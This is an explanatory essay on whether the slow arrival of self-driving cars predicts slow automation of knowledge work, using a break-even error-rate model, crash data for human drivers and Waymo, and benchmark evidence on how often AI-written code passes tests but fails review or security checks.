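# Error tolerance as a confound when comparing self-driving cars with AI knowledge work

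## The argument from self-driving cars and the difference in error tolerance

Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1980s. In the 2010s several people in the industry forecast that the cars were only a few years away, but they took longer to arrive. This history often comes up in debates about how soon AI systems will take over knowledge work such as programming, writing and research, and some people expect a similar wait there. Others answer that cars are a poor guide, because a mistake on the road can kill somebody within seconds, while someone can often catch a mistake in a draft or a program before it does harm.

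### The inference and the objection to it

The simplest version of the argument is that self-driving cars came into wide use long after the first impressive demonstrations, so AI in other work will too. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, reasons this way from experience. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he described a 2013 ride with a friend who worked at Waymo, Google's self-driving project. The car drove on the highways and streets of Palo Alto for about half an hour without anyone having to intervene, and he thought self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, engineers were still working on it, so he distrusted claims that 2025 would be the year of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and spoke of a decade of agents instead.

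The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already made a stricter version of the argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive, so he expected human-level AI to take at least as long as self-driving cars, and probably much longer. Brooks also listed forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who promised "complete autonomy" by 2017 in 2015, and in 2019 promised a million suitably equipped cars for the following year.

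Self-driving cars have since arrived in some places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless service operated in 14 cities that September. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in the same month, although it drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger. The cars were therefore delayed, and the question is what caused the delay.

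In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a common objection to Karpathy. He said that people often blame the delay in self-driving cars on how serious the consequences of failure are. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake once in 400,000 miles on average, or once in seven years, and a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to meet that standard. (The two figures agree only for someone who drives full time, since 400,000 miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 13,300 hours, or between six and seven working years.) Karpathy had already granted part of the point. He said that the gap between demo and product is especially large where the consequences of failure are too serious, and that this isn't true of many jobs, though he said it is true of production software.

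Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the same objection more fully two years earlier. In 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he then made similar bets about a dozen times. In *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) reflected on losing. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even compared with other human jobs. Most minutes are easy, and the most important thing is not to fail in the rare hard moments. Software engineers write tests and think over their code, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgments they can't check. He therefore saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back the automation of software engineering as much as it held back self-driving cars. But he also concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger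 than scores on academic tests suggest, and he expected to see that throughout machine learning. On his view, other work should see a similar but smaller delay.

Both men were pointing at a confound, a third factor that differs between the two things being compared and could itself produce the observed difference. A hospital that admits the sickest patients in its region may lose more of them than another hospital does, even if its surgeons are equally good, so a ranking of surgeons by deaths has to account for how ill the patients were. In the comparison between driving and knowledge work, the suspected confound is error tolerance, meaning how often a system may fail at a task and still be worth using, given the consequences of its failures. If self-driving cars came late because their users can accept so few errors, the delay is weak evidence about work in which users can accept many.

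The objection succeeds only if error tolerance differs enough between driving and knowledge work to explain years of delay. If it explains half the delay, the other half must have another cause, which may also slow knowledge work. Even if the objection succeeds, it removes one reason to expect slow progress in knowledge work without giving a reason to expect fast progress.

Factors other than error tolerance may also explain why self-driving cars took so long. In the same interview, Patel suggested that much of the time went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. He added that a car's computer must react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, and that each additional robot driver needs a new car, while another session with a language model costs little. Each of these factors could have slowed cars without slowing coding tools. They make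 driving an even poorer guide to knowledge work, but they also make it harder to attribute the whole delay to error tolerance.

### Skill, reliability and the date of deployment

People on both sides call driving "hard" without distinguishing the skill the task needs, the reliability its users demand, and when a product reaches them.

Karpathy's ride in 2013 showed that a computer had the skill to handle highways and town streets, but it showed very little about reliability, which is the share of attempts, or the length of operation, without failure. Suppose a car fails at random moments, once an hour on average. It would still complete a half-hour demonstration without a failure about 61 percent of the time, despite being some 13,000 times less reliable than the human driver in Patel's example.

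*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records Karpathy's slogan for the difference between a demo and a product: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a demo has to work once but a product has to work every time. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the view of AI as a normal technology, calls this difference the "capability-reliability gap" and describes it as a major barrier in the history of AI agents. No product literally works every time, but some have to come closer to that standard than others.

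Engineers often count that distance in nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90 percent to 99 percent. Karpathy told Patel that every nine takes about the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three of them in five years. If that is roughly right, a task whose users accept a single nine will reach the market years before one that requires equal skill but whose users insist on five.

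Deployment also depends on factors other than skill and reliability. Christiano judged in 2023 that the technology and regulation were mature enough for deployment, so the exact date of the tenth city depended largely on circumstance, and he thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride services. Karpathy thought that Waymo ran few cars in 2025 because they were not yet profitable. We can't tell from a product's arrival date alone which of these factors delayed it.

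### A break-even error rate

Error tolerance can be quantified with simple arithmetic. Let S be the value of the labour saved when an AI system does a task in place of a person, and let p be the share of attempts in which the system makes an error. The output may be reviewed before it takes effect, where review means any check by a person, a test or another program. Review costs v per task and catches a share d of the errors, called the catch rate. An error costs r to repair if review catches it and causes a loss L if review misses it.

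Every task then costs v for the review. With probability p there is an error, and the error costs r if review finds it and L if not. Using the system pays when the average cost is below the saving:

v + p[d·r + (1 − d)·L] < S

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate, the rate at which using the system costs as much as it saves:

p* = (S − v) / (d·r + (1 − d)·L)

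The break-even error rate is the saving left after paying for review, divided by the average cost of an error. If review costs as much as the labour that automation saves, the break-even rate is zero, and no error rate is low enough for automation to save money.

Here are two cases to work through. All the inputs are invented.

| | One-hour coding task, reviewed | One mile of driving, unreviewed |
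|---|---|---|
| Labour saved, S | $80 | $1 |
| Cost of review, v | $20 | $0 |
| Catch rate, d | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cost of a repair, r | $40 | none |
| Loss from a missed error, L | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Break-even error rate, p* | about 0.25 per task | 0.00001 per mile |

In the coding case, an average error costs 0.9 × $40 plus 0.1 × $2,000, or $236. The saving after review is $60, and 60/236 is about 0.25, so the tool can get about one task in four wrong before it stops saving money. In the driving case, nobody checks the car's steering before it acts. The break-even rate is $1 divided by $100,000, or one crash in 100,000 miles, which at 30 miles an hour is 0.0003 crashes per hour. Per hour, the break-even error rate is about 850 times lower for driving than for coding.

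Most of this gap comes from the size of the loss, which is 50 times larger for the crash. An hour of the programmer's labour is worth more than an hour of the driver's ($80 against $30), which adds a factor of about 2.7. Review accounts for the remaining factor of about 6.4, since the coding task would break even at 0.04 without it. The ratio also depends on the unit, and rises to about 2,500 if measured per job, comparing a ten-mile trip with a one-hour coding task.

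A factor of 850 is a little under three nines. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, three nines would take roughly five to seven years. This shows that a plausible difference in tolerance could add years of delay, which is enough to support the objection. Because the inputs are invented, the calculation can't establish how much of the real delay came from error tolerance.

The formula also shows that coding's advantage over driving is fragile. If the loss from a missed coding error rises to $100,000, the same as for a crash, and nothing else changes, the break-even rate drops from one task in four to about one in 170, and the gap with driving shrinks from a factor of 850 to a factor of 20. Better review can restore the tolerance. With a loss of $20,000 and a catch rate of 99 percent, the coding task again breaks even at one in four. To offset each tenfold rise in the loss, the share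 of errors that review misses must fall about tenfold. Error tolerance therefore varies across knowledge work, and a tool that is worth using to draft an internal script may not be worth using to change a payment system.

### The same choice in economic models

Several economic papers of 2026 model the decision to hand a task to AI, and they differ mainly in how they treat review. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the use of language models in security operations, makes the simplest assumption, that somebody detects every wrong answer and an operator then redoes the whole task by hand. In the terms used here, the catch rate is 1 and the repair costs as much as the original job. If prompting and checking take a quarter of the time that a person would need to do the work, the tool saves labour at any accuracy above 25 percent, leaving aside what the technology costs. This threshold is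 very low because assuming that every error is caught removes L from the calculation. In the coding example, with repairs at the full $80, a perfect catch rate gives a break-even error rate of 0.75. If one error in ten goes uncaught, the break-even rate falls to 0.22.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) keeps the loss but has no separate checking step. In its model, an organisation gives a task to AI when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the human's. The adjustment is a penalty for reliability, compliance and reputational risk, scaled by the organisation's sensitivity to risk. This works well enough for deciding who gets the task, but it hides a difference that matters when comparing cars with code, because a system that rarely errs and one whose errors are easy to catch can carry the same penalty.

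The model most similar to the break-even formula is in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). In it, a worker chooses how much to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, and each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. A worker who finds an error redoes the task and may also get it wrong. The best choice is either to work manually, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking, and a small difference in checking ability can abruptly change which of these is best.

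The coding example has the same three regions. Review costs $20 and saves $1,960 on each error it catches, so at a catch rate of 90 percent it is worth buying only if the tool errs more than about 1.1 percent of the time. It is cheapest to use the tool unchecked below that rate, to use it with review between 1.1 and 25 percent, and to have a person do the work above 25 percent. Users therefore partly decide the catch rate. As a tool improves, they have less reason to pay for review, and the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

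### Where the formula breaks down

The formula compares the AI system with a person who makes no mistakes. Real drivers crash and real programmers ship bugs, so S should include the losses the person would have caused. For unreviewed driving, if people crash at a rate of q per mile, this correction raises the break-even rate from S/L to q + S/L. If q is Patel's one mistake in 400,000 miles, the break-even rate in the invented driving example rises from one crash in 100,000 miles to one in 80,000.

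That result would justify a car that crashes five times as often as a person, and it is hard to imagine a city tolerating one. Much of the harm from a crash falls on people who never chose to ride, so the crash rate that is profitable for an operator can differ from the rate the public will accept. Huang and colleagues find a similar conflict in offices, where a worker can gain from delegating, given what he or she stands to lose, while the employer loses by it. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to specify whose L they are using.

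Rare, enormous losses cause a different problem, because L is an average and can hide them. Suppose a missed coding error usually costs $1,000, but one in 100,000 costs $100 million. The true average is $2,000, as in the table. A company that has seen only a few hundred missed errors has almost certainly never seen a $100 million one. It will put L at $1,000 and accept an error rate of 0.44, when the highest rate worth accepting is 0.25. And if a $100 million loss would bankrupt the company, the average is the wrong measure even when it is estimated correctly.

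Errors that occur together do similar damage. Ten thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake in the same week, when there are too few people to repair it, whereas ten thousand programmers would make different mistakes. Shared weaknesses also undermine review. Two independent checks that each catch 90 percent of errors let 1 percent through, but if the second check misses the same errors as the first, 10 percent get through. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that when people use AI to verify AI, correlated blind spots produce false confidence.

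Lastly, v is constant in the formula, but in practice it depends on how much there is to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can verify in seconds. By contrast, Karpathy complained that an agent can give him a thousand changed lines at once, which he still has to check for bugs and security holes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contains a simple model in which human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work wherever software can't check the output automatically. Even with perfect automatic checking, people still have to specify what they want, and that effort also grows with the amount of new work.

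Proportional growth would leave the break-even rate unchanged as long as there are enough reviewers. At $80 an hour, the $20 review in the coding example takes 15 minutes, so one reviewer can check 32 tasks in an eight-hour day. Suppose the tool has an error rate of 10 percent. With review, each task costs about $44 and saves $80. If the tool completes 1,000 tasks a day, the other 968 must wait or go out unchecked. An unchecked task costs $200 on average, so each one loses an average of $120 even though the tool's error rate is the same.

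## How reliable a driver has to be, and what catches its errors

The driving example in the break-even table used invented numbers and assumed that nothing checks a car's steering before it takes effect. Crash records give real failure rates for human drivers and driverless cars. The assumption about checking also needs correcting, because a car can stop, call for help or hand control to a person if there is enough time.

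### How often people crash

Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024 and had about 6.18 million police-reported crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. About 1.68 million of those crashes injured someone, and 36,297 killed someone. That is one police-reported crash for every 533,000 miles, one injury crash for every 2 million and one fatal crash for every 91 million. The death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, and NHTSA (2026) estimates that it fell to 1.10 in 2025.

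Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual driver crashes more often than these figures suggest. The National Safety Council, a US safety charity, estimates that 10.9 million drivers were in police-reported crashes in 2024, or one for every 301,000 miles driven. This figure is the one to compare with a robotaxi (a driverless taxi), because a robotaxi company also counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's count of crashed cars with the public's count of crashes makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

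Police records also miss many crashes. When the National Safety Council adds its estimate of unreported crashes, the total rises to 23.3 million drivers in crashes, or one for every 141,000 miles driven.

### How often driverless cars crash

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. The study covered Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact to the government, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes.

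The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records covering several companies, leaving 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which the automation was off. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver. Counting the "maybe" cases as crashes makes Waymo's record look worse.

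Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so 64 crashes works out to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

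The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Across the three larger deployments, most of the variation in the advantage came from the human rate, which ranged from 2.40 to 4.63 per million miles, while Waymo's varied fairly little, from 1.10 to 1.56. In San Francisco, the two groups drove on somewhat different streets, because the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within the city.

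The comparison also depends on a judgement about what a reasonable person would report. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no mileage figures to adjust for this. Waymo had no fatal crash in the study, but at the human rate for those roads we would expect only about one in 50 million miles.

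The study also criticizes the available data. No federal rule makes companies report how far their cars drive, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. They also found vague descriptions of damage and accounts that companies had redacted, some completely, and they consider reading every account by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

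Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more driving. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

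Waymo and IIHS report similar percentage reductions in crashes relative to human drivers, but different crash rates. For injury crashes per million miles, Waymo gives 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while IIHS gives 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts every alleged injury, adds an allowance for unreported human crashes, and weights the human benchmark towards the busier districts where its cars drive. IIHS makes neither adjustment to the human data and discards minor incidents from Waymo's data. The similar percentages are reassuring because the methods differ so much.

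Critics have found fault with Waymo's figures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be a poor guide to the present car. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which one fired are also down by 82 percent. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, point out that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything. The figures also cover only surface streets, so they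 don't measure safety on freeways.

The bigger problem for the question of error tolerance is that all of these numbers count crashes regardless of fault, so they are not pure error rates. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of its 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. Thirteen of the 64 were two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended the Waymo. If we count all ten crashes to which Waymo's cars clearly or possibly contributed most, they caused about one reportable crash per 5 million miles. A rough equivalent for people is the national figure of one crash per 533,000 miles of traffic, assuming that exactly one driver is to blame for each crash. The gap would then be about ninefold, but this comparison covers different roads and relies on accounts that the companies wrote themselves.

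### What the rates mean in hours and decisions

Programming and writing aren't measured in miles, so we convert miles to hours. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), drivers spent an average of 60.4 minutes a day at the wheel and covered 31.1 miles, which is about 31 miles an hour. The table rounds this to 30. Every row gives the crashes of an individual driver or car.

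| Driver and outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash | Hours per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers, police-reported crash, 2024 | 3.32 | 301,000 | 10,000 |
| US drivers, injury crash, 2024 | 0.93 | 1.07 million | 36,000 |
| US drivers, fatal crash, 2024 | 0.017 | 59 million | 2 million |
| People in the IIHS study, police-reported crash | 4.06 | 246,000 | 8,200 |
| Waymo in the IIHS study, police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 781,000 | 26,000 |

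A person in the IIHS study therefore drove about 8,200 hours per crash, or roughly four years of full-time work. A driver who makes ten small decisions a second about steering and speed would make roughly 300 million of them per crash.

The last figure sounds superhuman, and it is easy to misuse. The same driver is reliable to just under four nines per hour, a little over four nines per average trip of 12.7 miles, and eight and a half nines per decision. Someone who says that driving needs eight nines and programming needs two may only be comparing a tenth of a second of driving with an hour of programming. The driver also makes bad decisions more often than once in 300 million. If the steering is slightly off at one moment, the next few decisions correct it, so a crash usually takes a run of bad decisions.

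Even so, four nines per hour is hard to reach and to measure. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance argues that tests of machine learning reward good average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance. Her example is a standard test of reading handwritten digits, on which the best models score around 99.9 percent. The test has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so it can't show whether a model fails once in a million images or never.

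Patel quoted Karpathy a figure of one mistake "every 400,000 miles or every seven years", but the distance and the time match only for someone who drives full time. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* gives an average of 13,735 miles per licensed driver in 2024. At that rate, 400,000 miles takes 29 years, and seven years covers only 96,000 miles.

Patel's mileage figure is closer to the record than the seven-year figure. It falls between the 301,000 miles that an average driver covers per police-reported crash and the 533,000 miles that all traffic covers per crash. Seven years is too short, because an average driver crashes about once in ten years even when unreported crashes are included. Both figures describe crashes, although Patel called them mistakes. Drivers make mistakes far more often than once in seven years, usually without consequence.

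### How long there is between an error and the harm

The typical crash kills no one, although driving errors are usually said to be immediate and lethal. Of the crashes that police recorded in 2024, 72 percent damaged only property, 27 percent injured someone and 0.6 percent (about one in 170) killed someone. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes that year and that they cost $559 billion in total, or about $43,000 each. That average is less than half of the $100,000 loss in the hypothetical break-even example, but it includes only lost wages, medical bills, damage and administration, not the value of life itself.

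The sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling helps explain "immediate". In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system tightly coupled when each step quickly follows the one before, there is little slack, and the only buffers are those its designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, redo a step or improvise a substitute. Perrow was mostly interested in installations like nuclear plants, but the distinction also applies to a car.

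How much time there is to correct a driving error depends on the car's speed and on what is nearby. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet every second. If the driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard, the car stops after about 110 feet. If a pedestrian steps out 50 feet ahead, the car reaches them in little more than a second, which leaves no time for anyone to check anything. A car drifting sideways at a foot per second, with three feet to spare in its lane, has three seconds before it crosses the line. At walking pace, a car travels less than seven feet during the same reaction time. A driver who misses a turning can correct the mistake by going round the block.

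Most driving errors end harmlessly because driving has margins for error. Lanes are wider than cars, drivers leave gaps, and braking can often correct a late decision. When a collision does happen, these margins have often let the vehicles lose most of their speed first. Teoh and colleagues judged that 577 of the 736 crashes they studied were too minor for a reasonable person to report. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo analysed, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

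Other road users also compensate for a driver's errors. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was simulating its own product, but the result suggests that a second driver who reacts quickly could prevent most fatal crashes after the first has made a serious mistake.

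Human drivers crash once in 8,200 hours. If they make one serious mistake an hour, which is a guess, then margins and other people keep about 99.99 percent of those mistakes from causing a crash. Nobody reviews the driver in the sense used here, but this protection reduces the expected harm from an error as much as an excellent catch rate would.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, as Sataua reports. Waymo said that neither this nor a related incident caused an injury or a collision. The surroundings kept a serious error from causing harm all three times, but they might not have if a worker had been standing in the lane. Only a small share of driving errors are "immediate and lethal", but drivers can't tell beforehand which ones will be, so they have to be highly reliable.

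### Stopping, calling for help and handing over

Driving has its own forms of review, though each needs more time than the worst errors allow.

The safe stop is the quickest safeguard. When the software detects a fault or can't interpret the road ahead, it slows the car and stops it, preferably out of traffic. This works well for a failed sensor or a blocked street, because the software has detected the problem and the car has room to brake, but it is too slow for the pedestrian at 50 feet. It also doesn't help when the software fails to detect its own error. For example, a program that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will keep driving.

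Stopping can do harm too. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian after another vehicle threw her into its path. It then dragged her while trying to pull over, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. A stopped car is also an obstacle. Of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, 28 happened while the Waymo was stationary, although many of these cars may have been waiting at lights. Waymo says its crash figures include collisions with cars that stopped unexpectedly, but those figures would not include delays to the traffic behind.

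Remote assistance brings a person into the decision by letting Waymo's software contact an employee for more information about an unusual scene. Karpathy told Patel that this makes the empty driver's seat a little deceptive. He thinks the companies have moved the person to where passengers can't see them, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Federal crash records don't show whether a remote employee was giving advice or steering the car.

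Delay limits what remote staff can do. If they need ten seconds to connect, look at the scene and answer, a car at 30 miles an hour would cover 440 feet in that time, so in practice it has to slow down or stop while it waits. Remote staff can help it find a way round a fallen tree, but they can't stop it hitting a child who runs into the road. They also depend on the software to recognise that it needs help. This makes remote assistance something like a colleague who reviews only the work you were unsure about, and so never sees the mistakes you made confidently.

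In the third arrangement, supervised driving, the automation steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches and must be ready to take over. Unlike remote staff, this person can catch errors that the software has not noticed, and can act within a second or two if already paying attention. But people are bad at paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. IIHS warns that the monotony leads to fatigue and that many drivers trust the system too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* says that drivers struggle when they have to take control immediately, and calls it unreasonable to expect them to stay vigilant. The car's displays can alert drivers but can also distract them, according to *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025).

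Trained test drivers may do better. In the IIHS data, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 reportable crashes (17 percent) that Waymo's cars had without a driver, but in only 4 of the 53 crashes (8 percent) with a test driver in the car. We would expect this if test drivers catch many of the car's own errors but can do less about other people's. However, the numbers are small, and the supervised cars came from several companies and were often at an earlier stage of development. Even professionals can fail at this job, as when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

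In mid-2025, Tesla's supervised system went a few hundred miles between critical takeovers, according to Electrek (2025). If the distance is 300 miles and every missed takeover ends in a crash, the owner would have to catch all but one in about 820 to do as well as the human drivers in the IIHS study. Someone who drives 31 miles a day would face a critical takeover roughly every ten days. If the system improved to one in 10,000 miles, the owner could miss about one in 25, but would have to watch the road every day for an event that comes once in almost eleven months. Safety would improve only if the share of takeovers the owner misses grew more slowly than the distance between them.

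### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The simplest standard is parity, meaning that a driverless car should crash no more often than a person. But parity depends on which drivers are counted, and the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. NHTSA attributes 30 percent of road deaths in 2024 to crashes with a drunk driver. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, excluding those deaths would cut the human death rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a baseline but say that beating it does not make a deployment "safe", because the average reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

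In some of its research, Waymo uses a stricter comparison, a simulated driver who is sober and watching the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

Waymo evaluates each new version of its software against approval guidelines before release and sets out the evidence in a "safety case", a formal argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash record afterwards to check this process, rather than as the test for release. The company's public description of the process gives no crash rate that a new version must beat, so an outsider can't tell how the release standard compares with parity.

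Developers have good reason not to rely on road miles alone. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a calculation that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The lower figure follows from the human rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident that it was safer than people. Waymo has driven slightly more than that and still says it has too few miles to separate deaths from serious injuries in its results. A developer therefore has to approve a car before it can prove that the car causes fewer deaths than human drivers, which is what the public most wants to know.

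Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound as long as early crashes don't end the programme, but Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut both programmes down. If one notorious crash can end a programme, it makes sense for a company to aim for cars that are much safer than human drivers, even when releasing them earlier would save lives.

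The public and its regulators also seem to want cars that are safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Reimer told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but expanding services must be "magnitudes safer". If we take that to mean at least ten times safer, whether Waymo passes depends on which crashes we count. Its cars do about 3 times better than people on police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, between 5 and 6 times better on injury crashes by its own figures, and 19 times better on serious ones.

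In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after the cars entered the construction closure and another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" even though, by Waymo's account, the incidents had caused no collision. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a round of fixes. The regulator was judging the cars by their errors, including those that their surroundings had kept from causing harm. That seems reasonable where workers are on foot, since waiting for crash statistics would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. But it is a stricter standard than we apply to people, who also drive into roadworks by mistake and usually keep their licences.

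A car ten times safer than a human driver needs one more nine of reliability than a car that only matches one. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, that extra nine would take roughly two years. So even if matching a human took the same reliability in driving as in some other job, driving could reach the market about two years later because the public expects more of a machine than of a person.

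## Which mistakes in code are caught, and what the others cost

There is often only a second or two to correct a driving error. A change to a program usually takes hours or days to reach its users. On the way it may go through automated tests, code review, a release to a small group and a period of monitoring. If an error gets past all of these, the programmers can often still restore the old version.

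Suppose an AI agent writes a feature that lets an insurer's customers upload documents in a compressed archive. The code has three errors. It crashes on empty archives, loses the last document in one archive out of 10,000, and lets an attacker overwrite other files on the insurer's server by uploading a specially built archive.

### Automated tests

An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Large projects have thousands of tests. Running them takes little effort, but somebody has to write and maintain them. They catch anticipated errors and damage to features that used to work. A test with an empty archive would find the crash. Tests miss whatever nobody thought to try, which here probably includes the lost document and the attack.

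Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that this gap matters more for AI. We accept a human programmer's code after a few tests partly because we know what mistakes people tend to make. An AI agent's mistakes are harder to predict, so he wants far more tests for its code, ideally generated from a formal model of what the program should do.

SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, gives some idea of how much tests miss. It scores an AI model's fix by running tests on it. Other researchers later wrote stronger tests for the same problems, and these rejected 18.6 percent of the fixes that had passed, by the count of Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

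The gap was larger when people judged the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68 percent, so they were either stricter than the original reviewers or inconsistent. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

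That half is not comparable to a car's error rate. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which takes up the maintainers' time later but may never hurt a user. The agents also had only one attempt each and could not respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR does not interpret the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

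Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write a project's tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

Passing tests is especially poor evidence of security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 known vulnerabilities, without mentioning security. The agents wrote working code on 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack on only 25.1 percent. For flaws in handling files, like the one in the insurer's upload feature, the six agents averaged 24.3 percent. Asking for secure code helped a good deal, and one added sentence raised GPT-5.6-Sol's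 score from 24.7 to 46.2 percent.

Other tests also find frequent security flaws, though at different rates. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70 percent of the working code that agents wrote. Veracode, which sells security testing, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that more than 100 models had an average security pass rate of 56 percent, with no improvement over four years. The best recent model reached 68 percent.

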